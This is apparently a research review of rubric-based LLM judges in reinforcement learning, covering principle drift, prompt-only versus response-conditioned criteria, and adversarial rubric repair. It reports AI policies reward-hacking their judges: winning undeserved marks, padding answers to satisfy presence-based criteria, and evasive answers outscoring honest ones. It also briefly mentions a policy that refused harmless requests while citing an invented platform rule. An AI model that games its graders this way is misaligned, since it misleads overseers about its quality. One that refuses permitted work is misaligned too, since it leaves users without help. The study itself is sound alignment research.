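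Principle drift makes this quantity positive, but a positive value doesn't prove drift, because mutual information doesn't show which variable influenced the other. Suppose a stored rubric for a prompt rewards citing the relevant statute, and the policy trains on that prompt several times. Through ordinary learning, its later answers will cite the statute more often, so they will carry information about the rubric even though the rubric never changed. To detect drift, an experimenter has to change the response and see whether the criteria change with it. Drift also affects training only if it shifts some scores in a group more than others. If lenient criteria added one point to every response in a GRPO group, the average would also rise by one point, and the advantages would stay the same.

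The project page also describes a "Principle Cache", in which the judge writes principles once per prompt and reuses them for every response in the GRPO group. A group of eight then needs one set of principles instead of eight. The cache also keeps the principles the same across the group, which the information condition doesn't require. A judge that wrote a new set for each response would still meet that condition, but the sets can differ by chance, so it might grade one answer on accuracy and the next on warmth.

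| Judge | Can the response change the written criteria? | Do competing responses share them? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, reading one response at a time | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-GRM, reading several together | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt-only criteria, new for each response | No | No |
| IP-GRM with its cache | No | Yes |

The project has released a 16-billion-parameter judge, an 8-billion-parameter creative-writing model trained on its scores, and a fine-tuning dataset of about 8,000 examples. According to the lay summary, models trained with the method train more stably, are much harder to fool, and are noticeably better at creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks. The summary doesn't quantify these gains, but another group has measured the effect of having a judge write its criteria first.

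### A measured comparison

In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Max score responses one at a time under three sets of instructions. Under the first, it wasn't told to write criteria. Under the second, it wrote criteria after reading the request and the response. Under the third, it wrote criteria from the request alone and applied them to every response to that request. The table shows its accuracy on three benchmarks, with the number of responses per request in brackets.

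| Criteria | RewardBench (2) | RewardBench 2 (4) | RM-Bench (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None requested | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Response-conditioned | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Prompt-only, shared | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Prompt-only criteria beat response-conditioned ones by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points on three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the number of responses per request. That makes sense if separate lists of criteria make scores hard to compare, but three benchmarks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence of a trend. Unlike the response-conditioned instructions, the prompt-only ones asked for a minimal, non-overlapping list with the most important criteria first, which might help a judge even if it writes the list after seeing the response.

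They then trained a small judge, CE-RM-4B, to write better criteria from the request. For each request, the judge wrote four sets of criteria and used each set to score a preferred response twice and a rejected response twice. The reward for a set was the share of comparisons that the preferred response won:

$$R_{\text{criteria}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(s^{+}_{j}>s^{-}_{k}\big)$$

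Here $n=2$, $s^{+}$ is a score for the preferred response and $s^{-}$ is a score for the rejected one. If the preferred response gets 7 and 8 and the rejected one gets 6 and 7.5, the preferred response wins three of the four comparisons, so the reward for the criteria is 0.75. This reward can train a model to write principles in advance, which DeepSeek-GRM's developers had doubted was possible at scale. CE-RM-4B scored 89.0 on RewardBench and the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0, but CE-RM-4B started from a newer base model.

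For comparison, Hu and colleagues used similar data to train another judge, which wrote its criteria after reading each response. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps, on requests from a pool of 50,000. The scores below are from two versions of Arena-Hard and include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Judge's criteria | Group size | Arena-Hard v0.1 | V2, hard prompts | V2, creative writing |
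|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Response-conditioned | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| Prompt-only | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| Prompt-only, four scores averaged | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| Response-conditioned | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| Prompt-only | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The judge with prompt-only criteria produced the better policy on all three measures at both group sizes, and none of the confidence intervals overlap. The gap in creative writing grew from 5.3 points in groups of four to 9.2 in groups of eight. This is good evidence that fixing the criteria in advance can improve training, but the improvement may not come from preventing steering.

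The main alternative explanation is that fixing the criteria reduces noise. Hu and colleagues scored responses four times with CE-RM-4B under one set of criteria, and the scores had an average variance of 0.181 on the judge's ten-point scale. When the judge wrote a new set each time, the variance rose to 0.441. About three fifths of that variance came from differences in the criteria, which the judge wrote before seeing any response. If a set of criteria raises or lowers two responses' scores equally, using the same set for both cuts the standard deviation of the random error in the difference between their scores from about 0.94 points to 0.60. That would help training even if no response had ever influenced the criteria.

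The averaged scores in the table support this explanation. Averaging four scores mainly removes noise, and in creative writing it added 5.1 points, almost as much as switching from response-conditioned to prompt-only criteria. Averaging added less on the other two measures, so noise may not account for the whole difference. Testing a third judge that writes new prompt-only criteria for every response would separate the two explanations. If it did as well as CE-RM-4B, the improvement would come from hiding the response. If it did no better than the response-conditioned judge, the improvement would come from sharing criteria across responses.

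Arena-Hard is also an imperfect check, since the policy that refused harmless requests did well on the benchmark's creative-writing part. These runs lasted 250 steps, much shorter than the run that produced that policy.

CE-RM-4B's separation isn't complete either. When scoring, it is instructed to add a criterion called "Other Point(s)" if a response has strengths or weaknesses that the list doesn't cover, and to treat them as a bonus or deduction. Hu and colleagues included this so that the criteria wouldn't miss something specific to a response, but it lets the response influence the criteria again. In the tenant example, the evasive answer trails by 0.125, so a bonus of more than 1.25 points out of ten for its reassuring manner would put it ahead. The judge also sets the overall score using its own view of each criterion's importance.

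### EvalPlanner's learned separation

An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, separates the stages during part of its training but not when it is used. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained it to compare two responses by writing an evaluation plan, carrying it out step by step and then naming the better response. A plan can include criteria, tests for a computer program or a worked reference answer. With $x$ for the instruction, $a$ and $b$ for the responses, $z$ for the plan, $e$ for its execution and $v$ for the verdict, they write the process as:

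$$p(v\mid x,a,b)=\sum_{z}\sum_{e}p(v\mid e,z,x,a,b)\,p(e\mid z,x,a,b)\,p(z\mid x)$$

The last factor contains only the instruction, like the first stage of IP-GRM. Saha and colleagues enforced this restriction in the first round of training by giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the instruction alone and sampling five plans. The model then carried out each plan eight times with the responses in view, four times in each order. They fine-tuned the model on examples that reached the correct verdict, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

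The finished judge gets a different prompt, which contains the instruction and both responses. It still writes the plan first, but it has already read the responses, so the last factor in the equation becomes $p(z\mid x,a,b)$. The plans for the second round of training also came from outputs written with the responses in the prompt. EvalPlanner has therefore learned to imitate plans that ignore the responses, but nothing forces its own plans to ignore them.

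DPO doesn't penalize a plan for following the responses either. As Saha and colleagues define the training pairs, both outputs in a pair contain the same plan and only the executions differ. DPO compares the probabilities of the two outputs, so the plan's probability cancels:

$$\log\pi(z,e^{+})-\log\pi(z,e^{-})=\log\pi(e^{+}\mid z)-\log\pi(e^{-}\mid z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the judge writes the text, given the instruction and both responses. Such a pair teaches the judge to carry out a plan but gives no direct signal about the plan itself. Elsewhere the paper describes the pairs as also differing in their plans. Even then, the reward would depend on whether the verdict was correct, as in DeepSeek-GRM's training.

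One published example suggests that the imitation can work. A user wanted the name and type of a restaurant. The plan's reference answer gave the type as "French pub", as the source text did, while both responses said only "pub". The judge marked both down instead of changing the reference answer to match them. The reference answer was arguably too strict, but both responses were penalized equally, and the judge preferred the one that hadn't added unrequested details. Copying from a response would also do the most harm in a reference answer, as when GPT-4.1 repeated the policy's script in the screenshot example.

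Saha and colleagues ran several comparisons on RewardBench, though none tested the effect of hiding the responses:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B before training | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned with plans limited to a list of criteria | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuned with plans limited to verification questions | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned with unrestricted plans | 86.8 |
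| Unrestricted plans, then DPO | 90.5 |

Unrestricted plans improved the judge's score by only 0.6 points over training on verdicts alone, and DPO added another 3.7 points. When the plans were lists of criteria, the format closest to an ordinary rubric, the judge did no better than before training.

Style had little effect on the fully trained EvalPlanner's accuracy. On RM-Bench, the untrained Llama model's accuracy fell from 68.9 on easy comparisons to 63.3 on hard ones, where detailed and well-formatted responses can mislead a judge. EvalPlanner's fell only from 81.7 to 81.1. Either better plans or better execution of them could explain this. Saha and colleagues left training a policy against EvalPlanner to future work, so they tested its plans only on fixed responses, not against a policy that could learn to influence them.

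### What the judge still decides

If the judge writes all four criteria from the tenant's question alone and weights them equally, training favours the honest answer. The judge can no longer leave accuracy off the list in response to an evasive answer, but that answer can still win if the judge scores it too highly.

Enforced separation guarantees that a response had no influence on its own rubric, and a cache guarantees that the whole group faces the same rubric, but neither controls how the judge uses it. In the experiment at Meta and Yale, policies still learned to exploit a judge that had a prompt-only rubric for every request. Commitment reduced the pull of prior beliefs in Ebersole's day-care study, but people may feel bound by a standard they have stated, whereas a language model's earlier list is just more text in its prompt.

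The judge's reading of a criterion can also change over a training run. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift. It can happen because the policy's answers change, or because developers keep updating the judge on those answers. They propose measuring it for each criterion $c_k$ by comparing the marks at step $t$ with the marks at the start:

$$\mathrm{Drift}(c_k,t)=1-\mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c_k,x,y),\,s_0(c_k,x,y)\big)$$

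Nobody has yet validated the measure in experiments, as Shan and Shao acknowledge, and it can miss changes in how much a criterion affects the total score. Suppose the marks for accuracy originally ranged from 0 to 1, and the judge gradually compresses them into the range from 0.5 to 1 without changing their order or relative spacing. The correlation remains 1, so the measured drift is zero. But a given difference in accuracy now changes the total score by half as much, which has the same effect as halving the criterion's weight.

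Writing the rubric before the judge sees the response also doesn't guarantee a good rubric. In the early test by Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, principles barely helped without filtering. When responses share a rubric, any fault in it affects all of them. If the rubric leaves out accuracy, none of the eight responses in the group is checked for it, and the update can favour the evasive answer just as it did when the judge changed its criteria.

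### Making the separation real

The judge has to write the criteria in a separate call that doesn't contain the response. Telling it to write criteria first and ignore the response isn't enough, because everything in a prompt can affect what a language model writes. CE-RM-4B uses a conversation that starts with the request and adds the response only after the criteria are complete. Each further response then needs a new copy of the conversation up to the criteria, so that the judge doesn't see the earlier responses.

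Fixing the criteria first may not be enough in a long dialogue, because the prompt for a later reply includes the policy's earlier messages. One of those messages could redefine the task or suggest a standard, and criteria written from the whole conversation might adopt it. Developers can write the criteria from the user's messages alone, which loses some context, or have a fixed model write the earlier replies.

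The training system should store each rubric with its prompt and weights, and a program should add up the marks. Storing rubrics before training starts also keeps the policy's answers from influencing later rubrics. But a bad rubric then misdirects every update that uses it, so developers need a way to replace it that doesn't depend on which answers it favours.

Finally, the rubric needs a rule for criteria that seem not to apply. A judge might decide that the evasive answer makes no legal claims and so can't be inaccurate. What happens next depends on the rule, with the honest answer at 0.675:

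| Rule for the accuracy criterion | Evasive answer's score |
|---|---|
| Count it as failed | 0.500 |
| Skip it and average the other three | 0.667 |
| Count it as fully met | 0.750 |

Skipping a criterion that the answer doesn't address brings back weights that depend on the response. If the judge skips completeness as well as accuracy, the evasive answer scores 0.9, the same as when the judge chose its criteria after reading. But counting every such criterion as failed can be unfair, since "Gives the correct dose" shouldn't count against an answer that rightly recommends no drug. The rubric writer can avoid both problems by stating in advance, for each criterion, what mark an answer gets if it doesn't address it. For the tenant's question, an answer that never states the rule would get zero for accuracy.

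## What can a policy still exploit when the rubric is fixed?

Suppose a developer stores a rubric with fixed weights for every prompt before training, and a program adds up the marks. No response can then change the criteria applied to it, so the selection effect is zero. A policy can still get marks it doesn't deserve, or earn every mark fairly with an answer that is worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both problems.

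### Marks that stronger judges refuse

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had a weighted rubric from RubricHub, an existing collection of machine-generated rubrics. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. For each subject, the judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and gpt-oss-120b in the other.

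A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the policies' responses against the same rubrics. The panel supplied no reward. Because the responses, criteria and weights were identical, any gap between the two scores came from the marking. Mahmoud and colleagues track this verifier failure with an exploitation rate, calculated every 25 training steps:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

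Both sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at step $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a policy gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

| Training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
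|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3%, 19.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8%, 5.5% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of new credit was undeserved by the panel's standard. That share rises partly because real improvement runs out. But the policy's score on HealthBench, whose criteria it hadn't trained on, also fell to 27.7 by step 450, after rising from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate as the small one.

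The lower rates for gpt-oss-120b are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, because a mark counts as undeserved only if all three panel members reject it. They also scored each judge's agreement with medical and science experts, with 100 as perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Since gpt-oss-120b agrees with the experts about as well as the panel members do, some of the marks that the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower on these fixed responses, but the difference between the two judges became large in training.

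The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

| Error | Share | How it might look in the tenant example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a compound criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | The criterion requires the deadline for returning the deposit and the penalty for missing it. The answer gives only the deadline. |
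| Treating something implicit as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for writing to the landlord. The answer recommends a letter but gives no reason. |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion requires the rule on wear and tear. The answer discusses deductions in general. |

Each of these errors amounts to a more lenient reading of the criterion. The policies seem more likely to have found more and more places where the judge was already lenient than to have learned to change how it interpreted the criteria. The proportions of each type of error barely changed during training, and they were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors.

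### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, had it write responses, and then measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same text without the rubric:

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)\big]$$

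The policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $o$ after seeing the prompt $x$ and rubric $C$. The self-internalization gap is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell$, without the rubric minus the same average with it. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.4/0.5)=-0.22$. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11, because the policy now writes more like it would with the rubric even when it can't see it.

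The policy follows a rubric well when it can read one. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric. Without the rubric, the trained policy never scored above 0.38.

Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward was still rising. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a bad rubric, because it is measured against whatever the policy writes when it follows that rubric.

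### Good marks on an incomplete rubric

The medical run with gpt-oss-120b had passed every earlier check. The panel's score had risen with the reward, the HealthBench score had improved and the gap had kept closing. The panel then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

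The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually check. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6 percent was on absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but they cannot list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

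During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. With the weights given to each type, the rise adds about 13 points to the total score and the fall removes less than 0.2. The answers also nearly tripled in length.

The judges without a rubric were still told to assess the qualities in the table, including conciseness, and to pay special attention to factual errors. The correctness scale counted false claims, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. Meeting more presence-based criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims. The trained policy therefore hadn't necessarily become less accurate per claim, though someone reading medical advice has reason to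 care about the number of false claims too. The researchers trained only once in each setting and describe their explanation as correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal but attributes it more to how the criteria are added up than to the criteria themselves. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, training on medical rubrics raised the average score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that doctors wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a weighted sum, a policy that misses the main decision can make up the points with minor advice. The researchers tested this on 300 answers before any training. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the same change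 as from a harmless paraphrase.

A further experiment kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the marks combined. When a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, the policy recovered a third of the loss. When the judge gave one score for the whole list, it recovered nearly 40 percent. Making the answers 42 percent shorter recovered almost nothing.

The single-score result complicates the case for having a program add up the marks. A policy can steer a judge that is free to change weights between responses, but that judge can also mark an answer down heavily for missing the one thing that mattered. The reversal also depends on the subject. Two judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but in creative writing both almost always preferred the trained policy.

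### Does a rubric make a judge overlook other faults?

A judge with a rubric might notice an unlisted fault and ignore it, or it might stop looking for such faults. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call the second tendency criteria loophole bias. They had a language model make small changes to stories and role-play dialogues that targeted the scoring rules rather than real improvement. An attack succeeded if the judge's score rose by at least half a point for stories or ten points for role-play. Because scores also vary by chance, the table includes the rate at which unaltered texts met these thresholds.

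| Judge | Stories, unaltered | Stories, altered | Role-play, unaltered | Role-play, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 27% | 15% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 29% | 15% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 18% | 13% | 25% |

For stories, the changes raised the success rate by 8 to 12 points with every judge. This rate counts inflated scores, so it doesn't directly measure how often a judge missed a fault. Li and colleagues call the effect negligible in role-play, where the rubric deducts points for specific faults. That is true of the first three judges, but the rate about doubled for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two that reason at length before scoring.

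Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the rubric itself causes the problem. The judges compared pairs of responses with and without a rubric, after the worse response in each pair had been altered in similar ways. All six judges were less accurate with the rubric, but only by 0.1 to 2.2 points. On unaltered pairs, the rubric made five of the six more accurate. The bias therefore seems real but small in judges of that generation.

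When a dialogue contained 20 separate faults, judges that checked everything at once found no more than about 15. Checking each dimension separately removed that limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

### Repairing a rubric before training

A rubric can also reward the wrong answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. One question required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed that the drug never works. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100, and an honest one scored 36.

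The models wrote these rubrics before seeing any answer. Even so, an attacking model that could read the rubric found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8 to 26 percent of 150 questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 of the hardest questions, it never succeeded against reference rubrics that followed a careful statement of what the documents supported. The percentages are rough because they depend on which model decides which answers are dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate on the hard questions went from 33 to 76 percent.

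Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such attacks in *Rubric Armor* to improve the rubric before training starts. RubricArmor begins with a rubric written from the request alone. An attacking model then tries to write an answer $y_t$ that meets every criterion of the current rubric $\mathcal{R}_t$ but fails at the task. The attack succeeds if a verifier gives the answer full marks, $s(x,y_t;\mathcal{R}_t)=1$, and a separate quality judge, which can't see the rubric, confirms a serious defect.

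A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the same answer now loses at least one mark, $s(x,y_t;\mathcal{R}')<1$, and a reviewer agrees that the new rubric catches the defect without excluding valid answers. In one published example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, and the revised one also checks the location. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

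Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by having GPT-4.1-mini use them to score pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Averaged over nine test sets, it ranked the better response higher 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one step and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible defects and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

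Clearer criteria may also reduce verifier failure, because a criterion that states the correct fact leaves the verifier less to infer. On two of the three benchmark suites, the relative gains were largest with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the alternative verifiers.

In training, the advantage was smaller. Three small policies trained on 2,000 real user requests did best with RubricArmor's rubrics on 13 of 15 measures. Qwen3-4B's style-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard was 72.0 percent before training, 72.5 percent after training on one-step rubrics and 75.6 percent after training on RubricArmor's. Yang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, which is fair, since they didn't track undeserved marks during training. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and the experiments at Meta and Yale had already shown that a policy can fool it with invented rules and requirements.

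By default, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects, repairs them and reviews the repairs, so any defect it fails to recognise will survive every round. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken quality judge can introduce errors into the rubric. A policy in training also explores differently from an attacker that writes a few plausible bad answers, so it might still find something as odd as the refusals that cited a made-up platform rule.

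### Less exploitation, or a different kind?

Fixing the criteria makes it harder for a bad answer to win. With four equally weighted criteria, the evasive answer needs more than 0.5 in undeserved marks to beat the tenant's honest answer, for instance by getting the judge to score its accuracy above 0.7 instead of 0.2. When the judge chose the criteria after reading, the evasive answer won without any marking errors.

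Fixing the rubric is a reason to expect less exploitation in total, but training can offset this because the policy faces the same target each time it sees a prompt. Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to one estimate of what matters, and *Rubric Dropout* proposes varying the criteria during training for much the same reason. Fixed weights also let a policy make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones, which a judge with more freedom might not allow.

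None of these studies compares total exploitation under fixed and response-conditioned criteria while keeping the rest of training the same. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge but kept the rubrics fixed, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed how the marks were combined. Hu and colleagues trained policies against both prompt-only and response-conditioned judges. The prompt-only judge produced better policies, but the study measured answer quality, not how much of the reward was undeserved. The policies at Meta and Yale exploited a judge with prompt-only rubrics, but no comparison policies were trained against a judge that wrote its criteria after reading the responses.

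The evidence therefore shows that a policy can still exploit the grading heavily when the rubric is fixed, especially with a weak judge. It doesn't show whether any of that exploitation shifted to the grading from the choice of criteria. To find out, researchers would need two training runs that differ only in whether the judge sees the response before writing its criteria, with a gold judge checking the marks and the overall quality of answers in both.

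## Should criteria ever depend on the responses?

A fixed rubric can only reward what its writer thought of in advance. Reading some answers first might reveal faults and merits that the request alone doesn't suggest. This is partly why DeepSeek-GRM's developers wanted principles that adapt to the responses. People who grade answers also seem to adapt their criteria to what they read.

### People change their criteria while grading

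In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks. In the supplied task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known names from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Participants had 100 outputs and up to 40 minutes, and thought aloud while the researchers took notes.

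Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out their criteria by grading. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs.

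The study had only nine participants and essentially one task, which is too little to establish a conclusion that general, and it didn't test whether the revised criteria were better. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. They may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have relaxed it to match what the model could manage, which in an AI judge would be principle drift.

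However, the participants were working towards one set of criteria for all 100 responses, and some went back to change earlier grades. A judge that writes new criteria for each response does neither. The study supports reading a sample of responses before settling on a shared rubric more than it supports writing a new rubric for every response.

### What a rubric misses without examples

A rubric written from the request may separate bad answers from good ones but give two good answers the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much such errors matter in training. They study the usual objective, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Rank the starting model's answers from 0 to 1 by the training reward,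 and let $q(u)$ be the true quality, on the same scale, of the answer at rank $u$. The trained policy's expected quality is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-ranked answers. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the top tenth of answers gets about 40 percent of the weight and the bottom tenth about 0.4 percent. Errors in how a rubric ranks weak answers against each other therefore have little effect, but if it ranks an evasive answer near the top, training concentrates on that answer. The formula assumes that errors in the reward only change the order of the answers, and that training reaches the optimum.

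Their method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the request. The method uses this rubric to score a pool of answers from other models and selects the two best. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes them and turns the difference into new or sharper criteria, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them had done.

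The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on several kinds of rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Answers shown to the rubric writer | General requests | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
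| One pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of strong answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of strong answers from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This deliberate choice removes differences between the rubric writer's standards and the judge's, but it could make the method look better than it is. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria. The score there rose from 30.0 with prompt-only rubrics to 35.1 with the most refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on prompt-only rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Refining the rubrics postponed this decline but didn't prevent it.

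*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* found that writing rubrics without seeing any answers did much more harm. Its main test used 350 difficult pairs of answers from the benchmark JudgeBench. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and only 42.9 percent of the time with a rubric written from the request alone. When the rubric writer had first read eight sample answers, the figure was 66.8 percent.

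The full method, called RRD, raised it to 73.3 percent. If more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse and has the writer break it into finer ones. It then discards duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Finally, it gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with one another, so that one merit doesn't count several times.

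Despite the 66.8, sample answers alone didn't reliably improve judging. An unrefined rubric based on samples did slightly worse than no rubric with GPT-4o on a second benchmark, and with a large Llama model on both. Blind rubrics aren't always harmful either, since Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3-Max judged slightly better with shared criteria written from the prompt alone than with none. JudgeBench may exaggerate the harm from blind rubrics because its questions have right answers, and a rubric can't check for the right answer unless its writer has solved the question.

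Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, tested the simplest kind of example, a single sample answer from the same model that writes the rubric. They compared rubrics with and without it for five models on three benchmarks. The sample improved accuracy in all fifteen cases, by between 2.8 and 13.4 points. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 real user requests, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics:

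| Rubric used in training | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.8 | 25.6 |
| Written without a sample answer | 60.0 | 26.0 |
| Written with a sample answer | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| Written with a sample answer, from five points of view | 63.7 | 32.1 |

The last row is the paper's own method, in which GPT-4o writes criteria in turn as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Asking for more points of view helped about as much as adding the sample answer, and it helped more on the medical test. Each prompt's rubric stays the same throughout training.

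### Criteria that go out of date

Even a well-informed rubric may become less useful as the policy improves. A criterion that every answer in a GRPO group fully meets has no effect on the advantages. The policy may also develop faults that the rubric's writer never saw.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training by comparing responses. At each step, the model being trained writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is the same model, either before training or as it was one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, turns the differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, leaving about eight criteria. The method adds these to a rubric that people wrote in advance, and a judge scores the answers from the model being trained on the combined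 list.

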